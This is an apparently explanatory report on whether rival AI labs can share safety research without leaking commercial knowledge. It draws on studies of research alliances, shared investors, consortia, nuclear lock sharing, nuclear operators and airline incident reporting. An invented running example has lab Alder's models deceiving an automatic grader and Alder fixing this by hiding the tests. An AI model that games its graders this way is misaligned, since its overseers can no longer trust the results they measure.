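Companies act as though leaks are a real danger. *The Scope and Governance of International R&D Alliances* (Oxley and Sampson, 2004) examined whether research alliances among electronics and telecommunications equipment companies also included joint manufacturing or marketing. Combining these activities often brings a better product to market faster, yet 63% of the alliances were limited to research and development. Direct competitors, which sold the same products in the same places, were more likely to accept that limit and were especially reluctant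 to market products together.

The study measured what companies chose, so it can't establish that narrower alliances leaked less. It does suggest that competitors prefer a limited alliance to none. Oxley and Sampson also list what a partner can learn in a research alliance, and argue that some of this learning is probably unavoidable however carefully the companies set the limits. The examples from Alder and Birch in this table are invented.

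| What a partner can learn | Example | Can a research-only alliance prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| Hints about strategy and which ideas work | Alder still trains its models with automatic graders | Probably not |
| How its own performance compares | Alder's models finish more programming tasks than Birch's | Probably not |
| Which employees to hire | The engineer who found the fault in the grader | Probably not |
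| Written knowledge, such as designs and procedures | The code for Alder's second grader | Often, through contract terms |
| Tacit skills and routines | How Alder's engineers spot a failing training run | Often, by dividing up the work |

The unavoidable leaks in the first three rows could matter a great deal in AI, partly because a lab that learns whom to hire may also gain the tacit skills in the last row.

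Limiting an alliance to research protects electronics companies in a way that it wouldn't protect AI labs. An electronics company can keep its factories and sales networks separate, and its early research may be years from a product. Frankort and colleagues argue that companies are more open at that stage because early research has little immediate effect on competition for customers. When a frontier lab changes how it trains a model, the change can reach customers in the next release. Much of the competition between labs is in research, so an alliance limited to research would still cover some of their most valuable knowledge.

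### Which way the evidence errs

Companies choose their partners, which probably makes alliances look more productive than they are. In a separate test, Mowery and colleagues found that companies tend to ally with those whose patents they already cite. Some of the closeness between allies therefore existed before the alliance, and comparing them with unallied companies wrongly attributes it to the alliance. Comparing each pair before and after the alliance accounts for that earlier closeness, but two companies that were already converging would still appear to have learned from the alliance.

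Companies choose the form of their alliances, and this could bias Oxley and Wada's result in either direction. If managers pick joint ventures when they most fear a leak, those ventures start with the knowledge most at risk of leaking, and the study understates how well they protect it. If managers instead reserve joint ventures for partners they trust, the study overstates the protection.

Selection bias can also make these studies underestimate leakage. Managers who expect a partner to take too much can refuse the alliance or narrow it, so the alliances available for study are those they considered safe enough. A safety alliance might instead form because of a frightening accident or government pressure, between companies that would never otherwise have chosen each other, and so could leak more than these studies suggest.

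Citations are also a noisy measure of knowledge flows, according to research cited in Corsino's *Firm strategic behavior*. The paper notes that companies' patent strategies affect citation patterns. Patent examiners also add references that the applicant missed, including some to patents the inventor may never have seen, which inflates estimates of total learning. If these additions are as common before an alliance as after it, they mostly make a real change harder to detect. But if the partners start working on similar problems, examiners will add more references between their patents even if neither has learned anything from the other. That would exaggerate learning, mainly within the agreed subject.

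Citations can also understate leakage, because a company that has used its partner's ideas without permission has a motive to leave out the reference. A patent examiner may add it, but only if the ideas appear in a patent.

A patent citation doesn't show how the company used the earlier invention. Wada (2004), in *Running royalty and patent citations*, points out that a new patent may add to the one it cites or may "invent around" it, achieving the same result without infringing. Both require some knowledge of the earlier patent, but patents are public, so anyone can get that knowledge by reading them. Studies that don't compare allied companies with unallied ones will therefore tend to credit alliances with learning that came from published patents.

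For AI labs, the largest error comes from knowledge that never reaches a patent. Mowery and colleagues acknowledge that citations may miss tacit knowledge, but assume that it travels with written knowledge. That assumption is plausible for a manufacturer that patents its main inventions, but much less useful for Alder and Birch, because neither Alder's advice to hide the tests from the model nor Birch's use of it would appear in a patent. An investigator who counted citations between the two labs might find almost none and wrongly conclude that nothing had passed between them.

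This gap also affects the comparison between joint ventures and licences. A bare licence can operate with little contact between the companies' engineers, but a joint venture brings them together, where they can pick up unpatented methods unrelated to the agreed subject. Citations would miss that leakage, so Oxley and Wada's finding probably makes joint ventures look more secure than they are. The error would be greatest for companies that rely on secrecy.

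## Do alliances keep knowledge away from outside rivals?

Alliances probably slow the spread of knowledge to outsiders, but they rarely stop it. In the industries studied, outsiders seem to have learned from neighbours and from investors who dealt with both sides. But world science split into nearly separate halves during the First World War, which damaged research in both. Most of these studies infer leaks indirectly, from changes in how much companies patent, how many products they launch or whose work they cite.

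### Learning from the neighbours in Boston

Owen-Smith and Powell studied 58 biotechnology firms in the Boston area between 1988 and 1999 to find out whether a loose link to the local network is enough for a firm to benefit, or whether only well-connected firms do. They mapped 201 formal ties among these firms, 19 public research organisations (such as universities and hospitals) and 37 venture capital firms. They also mapped 1,559 ties between Boston organisations and others elsewhere.

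They recorded two things about each firm's place in each network every year. Membership meant having at least one tie to the network's largest connected group. Centrality meant how often the firm lay on the path between other organisations. They then estimated how each one affected the number of successful patent applications that the firm made that year. In simplified form, their model is:

*Expected patents = the firm's usual rate × effect of membership × effect of centrality × effects of age, size and other factors*

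The model compares each firm with itself in other years, so lasting differences between firms can't explain the results.

The estimates imply that a Boston firm applied for about 50% more patents in years when it belonged to the main local group. In the wider network, membership brought no benefit, but a firm whose centrality was one standard deviation above average applied for about 20% more patents. This fits the idea that knowledge leaks beyond the partners through local ties but not through long-distance ones.

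Boston's network became more commercial. In 1988, public research organisations took part in 76% of the ties in its main group, which would have fragmented without them. By 1999 their share had dropped to 41%, because biotechnology firms were increasingly working with each other and with local investors. Owen-Smith and Powell expected these newer ties to be more closed, so that centrality would start to matter.

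Their results only partly support this. Before 1993, a one-standard-deviation rise in local centrality was associated with 23% fewer patents, perhaps because academic partners avoided firms that tried to profit from a central position. Owen-Smith and Powell report that the same rise was associated with 28% more patents in later years, but that figure seems to measure the change from the earlier period rather than the total later effect. Adding the two estimates gives an effect close to zero, which would mean that centrality stopped being a disadvantage but did not become an advantage.

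So a Boston firm could apparently benefit from alliances it hadn't joined, provided it had a tie to the main group. Firms tied only to a small, separate cluster gained nothing. The study can't show what knowledge moved or who passed it on. Promising firms might also attract more partners and earn more patents, although the researchers found no sign that patents led to the ties.

Cedar might therefore learn from the alliance between Alder and Birch through a shared university or job market. But AI labs' formal ties may be less open than the ties that universities dominated in early Boston, because the labs are more like the later, more commercial Boston.

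### Investors and directors with a foot in both camps

Knowledge can also reach an outsider through an organisation that works with both sides. Pahnke, McDonald and colleagues (2015) studied this in *Exposed*, using all 147 American start-ups that made devices for minimally invasive surgery and were founded between 1986 and 2007 with venture capital funding. Of the start-ups' 751 investors, 133 had backed companies that competed with each other.

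Start-ups have to tell investors a lot about their technology and plans, and venture capital firms usually refuse to sign non-disclosure agreements. An investor may earn more by passing what it learns to whichever company looks most likely to succeed. One industry expert told researchers, "What is being leaked is product design and regulatory information."

Pahnke and colleagues measured innovation by counting the devices that American regulators approved for sale. Going from no competitor with a shared investor to one went with 30% fewer new products in a year. The loss depended on which company the investor favoured:

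- A start-up that had received fewer rounds of funding than its competitor from the shared investor introduced 55% fewer products. One that had received more rounds lost almost nothing.
- A start-up farther from the investor than its competitor introduced 56% fewer products, while one that was closer introduced 21% more.

We would expect these differences if investors carried knowledge from less favoured companies to more favoured ones. The researchers also found that competitors cited each other's patents about four times as often after they came to share an investor, while pairs that didn't compete did so a little less than three times as often. Much of the increase therefore had nothing to do with competition, but competitors seemed to learn somewhat more.

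The 30% figure is uncertain, partly because it comes from a model that gives the first competitor with a shared investor far more weight than later ones. When the researchers used a simple count of these competitors instead, the effect was no longer statistically significant. A comparison of similar companies before and after they came to share an investor with a competitor gave only weak evidence of an effect in the same direction. An investor with several competing companies might also give each one less help, which would reduce the number of products even if no information leaked.

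The results on investors' reputations make that alternative more plausible. The estimated loss was largest for start-ups whose shared investors had the best reputations. Pahnke and colleagues had expected these investors to be more careful, since an accusation of leaking could lose them future deals. The researchers suggest that such investors may become less willing to help a company once they have also backed its competitor.

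Sharing an investor can also benefit an industry. Pahnke, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Bankers or Brokers*, argue that venture capital firms contribute to technological progress by coordinating knowledge among the companies they fund. Both accounts could be right, because knowledge that one company loses may help another build a better product.

Cabezon and Hoberg (2026), in *Leaky Director Networks and Innovation Herding*, report that technology also spreads between competitors whose boards are linked by shared directors. Companies in dense networks of this kind become more like their rivals and earn lower returns. They spend more on research without developing stronger technology of their own. The spread is greatest where the law penalizes directors less for leaks, which suggests that legal penalties can prevent at least some of it.

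### Cutting the ties that lead to rivals

Companies try to prevent these indirect leaks. *Network Defense* (Hernandez, Sanders and Tuschke, 2015) followed the boards of 71 large German companies from 1990 to 2003. After communism collapsed, these companies began investing in Eastern Europe, where knowledge of local laws, suppliers and risks was scarce and valuable. German companies rarely shared directors with a direct competitor, but a typical company had four or five indirect links to competitors through its partners' boards.

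Companies responded to these links by ending ties with partners who were connected to their rivals, avoiding new ties of that kind, and moving into groups whose members were already tied to each other. Among pairs of companies whose relationship changed, each additional link from a partner to a rival raised the odds of ending the tie by about 75%. It cut the odds of forming a tie by nearly half. Companies that had entered more Eastern European countries, and so had more knowledge to protect, reacted more strongly.

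Trust between direct partners did little to change this. A company was just as likely to drop a partner with links to its rivals no matter how long that partner had been loyal. A long relationship made companies only somewhat less reluctant to form a new tie. This makes sense because Alder may trust Birch completely but have no influence over a third organisation that Birch deals with.

Hernandez and colleagues measured what companies did to protect themselves, so their study doesn't show how much knowledge would have leaked or whether the defences worked. It does show that managers with sensitive knowledge were willing to give up useful partners to protect it. Giving up such partners would be harder for a safety alliance, because a partner with many connections is also best able to spread a warning.

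### When science split in two

The closest case to complete closure in this evidence was between countries. When war broke out in 1914, scientists in the Allied countries, including Britain, France and later the United States, lost most of their contact with scientists in Germany, Austria-Hungary and the other Central Powers. After the war, Allied scientists continued the division with a boycott until 1926. Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018) measured the consequences in *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, using publications, citations and library records.

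Stamps in Harvard's library show how much the First World War slowed the arrival of German research. A leading German chemistry journal arrived about 26 days after publication before the war, about 500 days after in 1917, and still about 100 days after in the early 1920s. The delay for the British journal *Nature* rose only from 10 days to 27. Scientists also met less often. They held 443 large international congresses between 1900 and 1914 but only seven from 1915 to 1918, and in 1919 organisers excluded Germans from every international conference.

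Scientists cited far less recent work from the opposing camp. Its share of their references fell by 22 percentage points relative to the share for work from their own country, a drop of about 85% from its pre-war level. These citations stayed as low during the boycott as during the war. Scientists in neutral countries didn't reduce their citations of foreign work, which suggests that the division between the camps caused the drop, rather than a general change in science.

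Ignorance of enemy research is a better explanation for the drop in citations than a refusal to cite it. Iaria and colleagues found that citations of enemy work published before the war, which scientists on both sides already knew, didn't fall after 1914. The titles of papers from the two camps also became less alike, a sign that their research was moving apart.

Scientists who had depended on the opposing camp's best work suffered most. Before the war, about a third of American biochemists' references to leading research were to work from the opposing camp, mainly Germany, while American biologists relied more on work done at home. After 1914, the estimates imply that the biochemists' output fell by about 30% compared with the biologists'. Across all countries, scientists who had relied on the opposing camp's leading research also produced less work that earned Nobel Prize nominations and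 introduced fewer new scientific terms that later appeared in patents.

The boycott also hurt the side that organised it. The American biochemists were on that side, and citations fell somewhat more among Allied scientists than among those they excluded. The study can't fully separate the effects of the boycott from those of the war. But the boycott clearly kept Allied scientists away from research that many of them needed in Germany, whose scientists had won more than 40% of the pre-war Nobel Prizes in physics and chemistry.

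Closure also hurt strong researchers more than weak ones. Scientists with above-average output before the split lost between five and fifteen times as many papers as those with below-average output. This fits the theory of absorptive capacity, because the people best able to use outside knowledge lose the most when it is cut off. If the pattern holds in AI, a closed alliance would slow an outsider just behind the leading labs more than one that could barely use their findings.

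The comparison with AI is loose in other ways. In 1917 a blockade could delay a journal for more than a year, whereas a paper posted online today reaches every lab at once. An AI alliance could keep knowledge from outsiders to a similar degree only if its members stopped publishing and kept their staff from talking or leaving. The war caused most of the separation between the two scientific camps, and no agreement between companies has comparable power.

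### What competitors gained from research consortia

Research consortia, in which several competitors fund a shared programme, are a more ordinary comparison. In *When Do Research Consortia Work Well and Why?*, Branstetter and Sakakibara (2002) studied many Japanese government-sponsored consortia. They counted the patents members obtained in each consortium's target technology before, during and after taking part.

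Consortia produced more when their members had more to learn from each other and when they concentrated on basic research, but less when members competed closely for the same customers. This is discouraging for frontier labs, which have much to learn from each other but sell similar products. In an earlier study, from 1998, the same two economists found that companies that joined consortia often spent more on their own research and obtained more patents from it.

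In 1987, fourteen American chip makers formed a consortium called SEMATECH, with about $100 million a year from the US government. In *High-Tech R&D Subsidies*, Irwin and Klenow (1996) compared members' research spending with that of other American chip companies. They estimated that SEMATECH led its members to cut their own research spending by a total of about $300 million a year, or roughly 9%.

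Irwin and Klenow wanted to know why companies joined the consortium. Total spending should have risen if members used it to commit each other to research that would benefit everyone, and fallen if they used it to avoid paying for the same work several times. The cut in spending supports the second explanation. It probably means that members got more research for their money, though it could also mean that some of them did less research.

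If two labs in a safety consortium stop duplicating each other's safety tests, each could spend the savings on making its models more powerful. Capabilities would then advance faster even if neither lab learned anything about the other's methods.

Neither study measured how much outsiders learned, so members' gains don't prove that the consortia kept knowledge in. Some of SEMATECH's knowledge may have reached outsiders through equipment suppliers. Its members were reluctant to share their own manufacturing processes, and the consortium soon turned to improving the equipment that chip makers buy. Suppliers want to sell to as many chip makers as they can, so improvements that members had helped pay for could reach companies that had never joined.

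### Who stands between the AI labs

This evidence suggests that a safety alliance could keep detailed methods from a distant newcomer fairly well, but would probably struggle to keep its main findings from a nearby rival with the same suppliers and investors. AI labs share several kinds of third parties, and the table gives hypothetical examples of what each might learn about Alder and how that could help Cedar.

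| Third party | What it could learn about Alder | How that could help Cedar |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud provider, which rents out computing power | When a large training run starts and how long it lasts | Its engineers recommend a similar set-up to Cedar |
| Investor | Release plans and results that Alder hasn't published | It owns a larger stake in Cedar and passes on advice |
| Evaluator, which tests models for dangerous behaviour | What an unreleased model can and can't do | The same staff later advise Cedar on its models |
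| Contractor that writes or grades training examples | Which tasks Alder trains on and what counts as a good answer | It sells Cedar similar examples |

Some of these third parties have more reason to leak than others. An investor may profit directly by helping one lab at another's expense, as the start-ups' investors apparently did. A contractor can reuse what it learned without thinking of it as a secret. An independent evaluator has less to gain and would lose its access if labs stopped trusting it. Still, the surprising result for reputable investors is a reason not to rely on reputation alone.

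Most of these routes would exist without an alliance. A cloud provider can see the size of Alder's training run whether or not Alder talks to Birch, so the alliance does not cause any leak of that fact. The alliance adds to the risk when it gives a third party access it would not otherwise have, for example by hiring one evaluator to test every member's unreleased models or by storing joint research with a provider that also serves Cedar.

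Alder could copy the German companies and drop any supplier that also works for Cedar. That may be possible with a contractor but would be much harder with a cloud provider, because few companies can supply enough computing power to train a frontier model. Alder could more easily limit what each third party sees. An evaluator can test a model through a restricted connection without learning how Alder trained it, and a contractor can grade answers without knowing which model produced them. But these limits make it harder for an evaluator to find the causes of a fault, which is often what the other labs most need to know.

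## What happened when rivals in other fields shared only safety knowledge?

The companies in the patent studies formed alliances mainly to make better products. Fewer rivals have tried to share only what prevents accidents or misuse. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union how it locked its nuclear weapons. American power companies privately compare faults in their reactors, and American airlines pool reports of near-misses.

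Little else appears to have leaked through these exchanges, mainly because people could describe a lock or an incident without explaining how to build the weapon, reactor or aircraft. Aid for civil nuclear programmes is a less reassuring precedent, because governments hoped to spread nuclear energy and research without spreading nuclear weapons, and scholars disagree about how well they succeeded.

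### A lock for the other side's weapons

A permissive action link is a lock that prevents anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without the right code. American engineers developed the first ones around 1960, when the United States kept many nuclear weapons in Europe. Visiting members of Congress had found some of them loaded on allied aircraft, guarded by a single American soldier. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered locks for the American weapons assigned to NATO.

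His administration also decided to tell the Soviet Union, its main enemy, about the idea. John McNaughton, the Pentagon's chief lawyer, described American precautions against unauthorised use in a speech on arms restraint at the University of Michigan in December 1962. Bucknall and colleagues write that the United States shared basic designs for the locks with the Soviet Union in the early 1960s. Both governments could see that a good lock on a Soviet missile would also protect American cities from a rogue Soviet officer.

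The United States withheld its codes, the detailed circuits and everything about the warhead. It could easily separate these secrets from what it shared because the early locks were little more than combination locks on the weapon's arming circuit. An engineer could explain one in a few minutes to someone who knew nothing about warheads.

Nothing on the public record suggests that the Soviet Union learned about American warhead design from the disclosure. But the Soviets had tested their first atomic bomb in 1949 and had hydrogen bombs by the mid-1950s, so they had less to learn than a country starting from nothing. Soviet engineers later put locks on their own weapons. It is hard to establish how much they owed to the American example, since the Cuban missile crisis had given Soviet leaders their own reasons to worry about control.

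Even a lock that can be shared without revealing anything else about the weapon has some military value. A government that trusts its locks can station weapons closer to the front or keep them ready to fire, instead of storing their parts separately. The United States accepted that risk with the Soviet Union, which already kept many weapons ready. AI labs face the same problem when a safety fix they share makes a rival's model fit to sell.

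### When the lock is hard to explain

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, uses this history in *Keep your enemies safer* (2024) to explain why states share nuclear safety technology with some rivals and withhold it from others. He argues that the decision depends largely on how complex the technology is. A state can share a simple safety device by describing it, without revealing the weapon's design. Sharing a complex one requires experts from both sides to work together for a long time, because much of the know-how is hard to write down. That contact puts other secrets at risk.

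The locks later became harder to share. American engineers built them deep into the warhead, so that a thief couldn't bypass one without taking the weapon apart, and added features such as a limit on wrong guesses. To teach another country to build such a lock, they would have had to explain a good deal about how the warhead's arming system works.

Later exchanges with other countries went less smoothly than the first. The one with Russia was the most successful. Russian weapons scientists had met their American counterparts in 1988 for the Joint Verification Experiment, in which each country measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site. When the Soviet Union collapsed, both governments feared that someone would steal poorly guarded plutonium or uranium. Between 1994 and 2005, the two countries exchanged methods for keeping nuclear weapons and materials secure. Siegfried Hecker,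 who directed the Los Alamos weapons laboratory when the exchanges began, attributes much of the trust behind this work to the personal contacts made in 1988.

American laboratories began a similar exchange with China in 1994. It ended in 1999 because a congressional committee accused China of stealing American warhead secrets, though the accusations were mostly about espionage and don't establish that the safety exchange leaked anything. A safety alliance between AI labs might also end if one lab came to suspect another of theft, even if the alliance wasn't the source of the leak.

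The United States helped Pakistan protect its nuclear weapons without working on the warheads themselves. The New York Times reported in 2007 that Washington had spent almost $100 million since 2001 on helping Pakistan guard its arsenal, including on helicopters, night-vision equipment and training. American officials had considered sharing permissive action links but worried about the legal barriers to helping a country outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Pakistani officials worried that an American lock might contain a hidden switch for disabling their weapons. Fences and guards protect a weapon less well than a lock inside it, but neither country had to show the other a warhead.

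Even when one side only confirms or rejects ideas, a well-informed partner can learn a lot about a design by choosing the questions. Richard Ullman, a Princeton political scientist, revealed in 1989 that American officials had helped France improve its nuclear weapons in the 1970s through "negative guidance". French scientists described what they were planning, and the Americans told them when they were on the wrong track. The Americans were deliberately helping an ally, so this was not a leak.

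Governments have had more success when they agree beforehand on what to check and limit the equipment to collecting that information. Under the Open Skies Treaty, countries fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over each other's territory. As Bucknall and colleagues explain, the parties agree on which sensors the aircraft may carry and how much detail they can record. The observed country may inspect the aircraft first or supply its own. In the late 1990s, American and Russian engineers worked on detectors that would check a sealed container for weapons-grade plutonium and show only a green or red light. An AI lab could similarly let an evaluator run an agreed test and report only whether the model passed, though this narrow check would miss unexpected faults.

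### Did peaceful nuclear aid spread the bomb?

Civil nuclear cooperation was a more ambitious attempt at separation, between peaceful and military uses. Since the 1950s, governments have supplied reactors, materials and training to other countries on the understanding that the recipients would use them for peaceful purposes. The agreements define a permitted purpose, as a safety-only AI alliance would, but much of the underlying physics and engineering is also useful for weapons.

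For *Spreading Temptation* (2009), Fuhrmann assembled a dataset of more than 2,000 civil nuclear cooperation agreements that pairs of countries signed between 1950 and 2000. He found that countries receiving such help were more likely to start a nuclear weapons programme and to build a bomb, especially if they also faced security threats. This was true even of help that most suppliers considered harmless, such as training scientists or providing a research reactor. Fuhrmann also examined India and Pakistan in more detail and concluded that "'proliferation-proof' nuclear assistance does not exist".

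India is the best-known example. Canada supplied it with a research reactor in the 1950s, and the United States supplied heavy water to run it. India had promised to use the reactor peacefully, but in 1974 it exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from the reactor and described the explosion as peaceful.

Fuhrmann's statistics are harder to interpret than that story. A government that already wants a bomb has more reason to sign cooperation agreements, so ambition rather than aid could explain some of the association. Agreements also tend to go to countries with the industry and scientists to use them, which are better placed to build weapons anyway. Fuhrmann's finding that threatened countries respond most strongly fits his theory that aid creates a temptation, but it also fits the idea that threatened countries seek more aid.

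The next year, the journal published *Correspondence*, a reply by four critics (Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues, 2010) together with Fuhrmann's response. Kroenig's research links the spread of nuclear weapons to a much narrower category of "sensitive" assistance, which includes weapon designs and plants for making bomb material. The difference matters to anyone designing a limited alliance. If only sensitive assistance is dangerous, suppliers can list the dangerous items and share the rest. But if Fuhrmann is right that general training and experience also add to the risk, no list of forbidden items would remove it.

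The most detailed challenge is Miller's *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017). He asked whether countries with nuclear power stations were more likely to start weapons programmes than countries without them. His data had one observation per country per year from 1954 to 2000.

| Country's situation in a given year | Observations | Annual chance of starting a weapons programme |
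|---|---|---|
| No power reactor operating | 5,606 | 0.25% |
| Power reactor operating | 592 | 0.17% |
| No power reactor operating or under construction | 5,418 | 0.20% |
| Power reactor operating or under construction | 780 | 0.51% |

In the upper pair of rows, power stations appear to make no difference. In the lower pair, which also counts reactors under construction, the risk more than doubles. If there were no real difference, chance would produce a gap that large about one time in ten. The higher rate is also based on only about four new weapons programmes, so coding one or two cases differently would change it a good deal.

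Miller then accounted for other differences between the countries, such as wealth, industry and military rivalries. In seven of his nine statistical models, nuclear energy was associated with a slightly lower chance of starting a weapons programme, and the effect wasn't clearly different from zero in any of the nine. He acknowledges that any effect is hard to detect because countries so rarely start weapons programmes. But the history also suggests that energy programmes don't make weapons programmes more likely. Of the 17 countries that pursued nuclear weapons after 1954, ten had an energy programme at some point during that pursuit, but only five had the energy programme first. Another 28 countries had energy programmes and never pursued a weapon.

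The two studies measured different things, so this does not overturn Fuhrmann's result. More than twenty countries in Fuhrmann's data signed agreements related to nuclear power but never began building a power reactor. Miller also left out research reactors, the type that produced India's plutonium. He says that testing whether nuclear know-how in general leads to weapons would be almost circular, since nobody can build a bomb without that know-how.

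Miller agrees that energy programmes make a country technically more able to build a bomb, but argues that political pressures discourage it from doing so. A power programme brings foreign suppliers, inspectors and spies, who may notice a secret weapons programme. It also makes the country dependent on imported fuel and equipment, which it could lose if it were caught. Supplier governments deliberately strengthened this pressure. In 1978 the United States began requiring its customers to accept safeguards on all their nuclear facilities, including those that other countries had supplied, and the main group of supplier countries adopted the same rule in 1992.

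These restraints may be weakening. Miller notes that the United States has lost much of its share of the nuclear market. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington research organisation, also warns that the United States is becoming less able to use civil nuclear sales to discourage weapons programmes. CNAS (2026) sees new reasons to doubt that the world's relatively good record will last.

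On balance, the nuclear evidence suggests that cooperation spreads capability more reliably than it spreads weapons. This is only mildly reassuring for AI labs. A country needs years and large, visible facilities to turn nuclear know-how into a bomb, which gives others time to object. Birch could put Alder's repaired grader to commercial use within weeks, inside its own data centres, and would lose no essential supplies if Alder found out. But the worst outcome of civil nuclear aid was a new nuclear-armed state, whereas a leak between two leading labs would mostly narrow the gap between them.

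### Power companies that share a reputation

Nuclear operators have shared safety knowledge more directly. In September 1977 a valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio, and the operators, misled by their instruments, cut back the emergency cooling. They recovered before the core was damaged. Eighteen months later much the same thing happened to a reactor from the same manufacturer at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, but this time part of the core melted. The manufacturer and the regulator knew about the earlier incident, but nobody had made sure that the operators at Three Mile Island knew about it.

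American power companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) later in 1979. It collects reports of equipment failures and mistakes, works out which ones matter to other plants and sends the lessons to every member. It also inspects plants, using teams that include staff from other companies. Once a year, according to Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power*, INPO shows the industry's chief executives a ranking of their plants from best to worst in a closed session, so those with badly run plants see them ranked low in front of their peers.

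These companies cooperate because the public and the regulator tend to judge them together. A serious accident at one plant could lead to shutdowns, new rules and lost support for all of them. Rees's title, *Hostages of Each Other*, refers to this shared fate, and he regards the industry's self-regulation after Three Mile Island as a surprising success.

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) shares its findings freely among members but keeps them from everyone else, mainly because they could embarrass operators rather than because they are technically valuable. Operators might stop admitting mistakes if newspapers could print them. When a campaign group sued to see INPO reports held by the federal regulator, an appeals court ruled in 1992 that the regulator could keep them confidential.

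The comparison with AI is limited because most American power companies in 1979 were regulated monopolies in their own regions, so a company in Ohio lost no customers by helping one in Pennsylvania. The valuable designs belonged mainly to the manufacturers that sold the reactors. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) is therefore evidence that companies will share embarrassing information if they fear the same disaster, but it provides very little evidence about whether direct competitors could do so without leaking commercial secrets.

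The same idea spread across political borders. Operators from both sides of the Cold War founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators in 1989, three years after the Chernobyl disaster. In 1991 its members began inspecting one another's plants, building on INPO's experience, according to *Reflections on the WANO Peer Review Process*. Soviet-designed and Western reactors differ in many ways, but operators of one kind can still learn from a badly planned repair or a missed alarm at the other.

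Operators who share a fate can still miss dangers. In 2002, workers at Davis-Besse, the plant with the stuck valve, discovered that acid had eaten a hole the size of a football in the lid of the reactor vessel. The damage had been growing for years while INPO and the regulator inspected the plant.

### Airlines that report their mistakes

Airlines are more like AI labs in one way, because they compete for the same customers. American airlines learned the value of sharing warnings from a crash that one of them might have prevented. In December 1974 a TWA plane hit a mountain on its way to Dulles airport near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. It had descended too early because the pilots misunderstood how low their clearance allowed them to fly. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly escaped. United warned its own pilots,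 but the warning didn't reach TWA's.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American airlines, responded by inviting pilots to report such incidents. Pilots were reluctant to confess to an agency that could take away their licences, so in 1976 the space agency NASA took over the reports. NASA has aviation expertise but no power to punish pilots. Its staff remove names and other identifying details, then publish the reports in a database that anyone can search. The FAA also agreed not to penalise most accidental violations if the pilot reports them within ten days.

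Airline safety reporting is an open channel, in Owen-Smith and Powell's terms. Every airline has access, and a competitor that reads the reports learns what went wrong but not whose crew was responsible. A typical report describes a confusing chart or a misheard instruction and contains almost nothing about how an airline sets its prices or plans its routes.

A newer programme, launched by the FAA in 2007, handles more revealing material. Airlines contribute data from their aircraft's flight recorders and internal reports from their staff. This material could show a competitor how an airline trains its crews or saves fuel, so MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, holds the data and combines it. A participating airline can compare its own rate of unstable landing approaches with the industry average, but it can't look up a named competitor's rate. The combined data lets airlines find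 dangerous patterns that would be too rare for any of them to spot alone.

Both programmes have lasted, which suggests that airlines haven't found them commercially harmful, though a direct test for leaks would be stronger evidence. Airlines know a lot about each other from public timetables and fares, and they buy their aircraft from the same few manufacturers, so they may have few technical secrets to lose. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team, which brings together airlines, manufacturers and the regulator, reported that the risk of dying on an American commercial flight fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008. Shared data was only one cause, alongside better cockpit warning systems and training.

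### What made the safety knowledge separable

The successful exchanges mostly dealt with operating experience rather than research. Pilots reported misheard instructions, and power companies reported stuck valves. Permissive action links came from engineering research, but the United States could share the useful idea without sharing that research. The Russian exchange comes closest to joint technical work, and it depended on years of personal contact and an unusual emergency. The evidence that rivals can share warnings is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they can do research together and limit it to safety.

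AI labs can write incident reports. Alder, for example, could report that its grader was deceived without revealing the repair. An organisation that the labs trusted could remove the lab's name from each report and look for patterns across many reports, as NASA and MITRE do for airlines. But there are so few frontier labs that removing the name may achieve little, since a reader who knows the field could often guess the lab from the kind of model involved.

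AI has several candidates for a trusted intermediary, but none has a comparable record of protecting rivals' secrets. Part of NASA's advantage was that it didn't compete with airlines or regulate them. An AI intermediary would also need enough expertise to understand the reports, and many people with that expertise work for the labs or may want to later.

A disaster at one AI lab could bring strict laws for all of them, as Three Mile Island did for power companies, but a smaller failure might only send that lab's customers to a competitor. Labs therefore have less reason to warn each other about faults in a single lab's models than about dangers that could discredit the whole industry.

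Some areas of AI research have a safety part that can be separated out, as the early locks could be, and others don't. Alder's method of detecting the cheating is like those early locks, but Alder's repair is more like the later locks, which engineers built into the warhead.

The largest difference from AI is that airlines and power companies operate machines that other companies design. They can discuss accidents in detail because the most valuable technical secrets belong to a manufacturer such as Boeing or Westinghouse. A frontier lab both designs and runs its models. When a model misbehaves, the cause will often lie in how the lab built it, so a thorough incident report can reveal the lab's methods.

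## Which kinds of AI safety research also improve capabilities?

Safety research overlaps most with capability research when it changes how a lab trains its models. A method that makes a model do what people want usually also makes it a better product, and a rival can copy the method. Tests for dangerous abilities, safeguards against misuse and incident reports are less useful to a rival trying to improve its own models, though they can reveal how good a lab's models are. Interpretability, the study of how a model works inside, falls somewhere in between.

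### Human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback is the best-documented case of safety research that also improves capabilities. Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind, which were already competitors, published an early version in 2017. They wanted to train AI systems on goals that people can recognise but can't easily write down. In one experiment, a person watched pairs of short clips of a simulated robot and picked the one that looked more like a backflip. The robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 of these choices, which took the person less than an hour.

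Labs later applied the method to language models in three steps:

1. People write good answers to sample requests, and the lab trains the model to imitate them.
2. People compare several of the model's own answers. The lab uses their choices to train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which answer people will prefer.
3. The lab trains the first model by reinforcement learning to write answers that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from its earlier behaviour.

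The reward model learns its scores from a simple rule:

*Chance that people prefer answer A to answer B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))*

If answer A scores one point more than answer B, the reward model predicts that people will choose A about 73% of the time. This rule isn't specific to safety. People prefer answers that are honest and polite, but they also prefer answers that are correct, clear and relevant, and training improves all of these qualities together.

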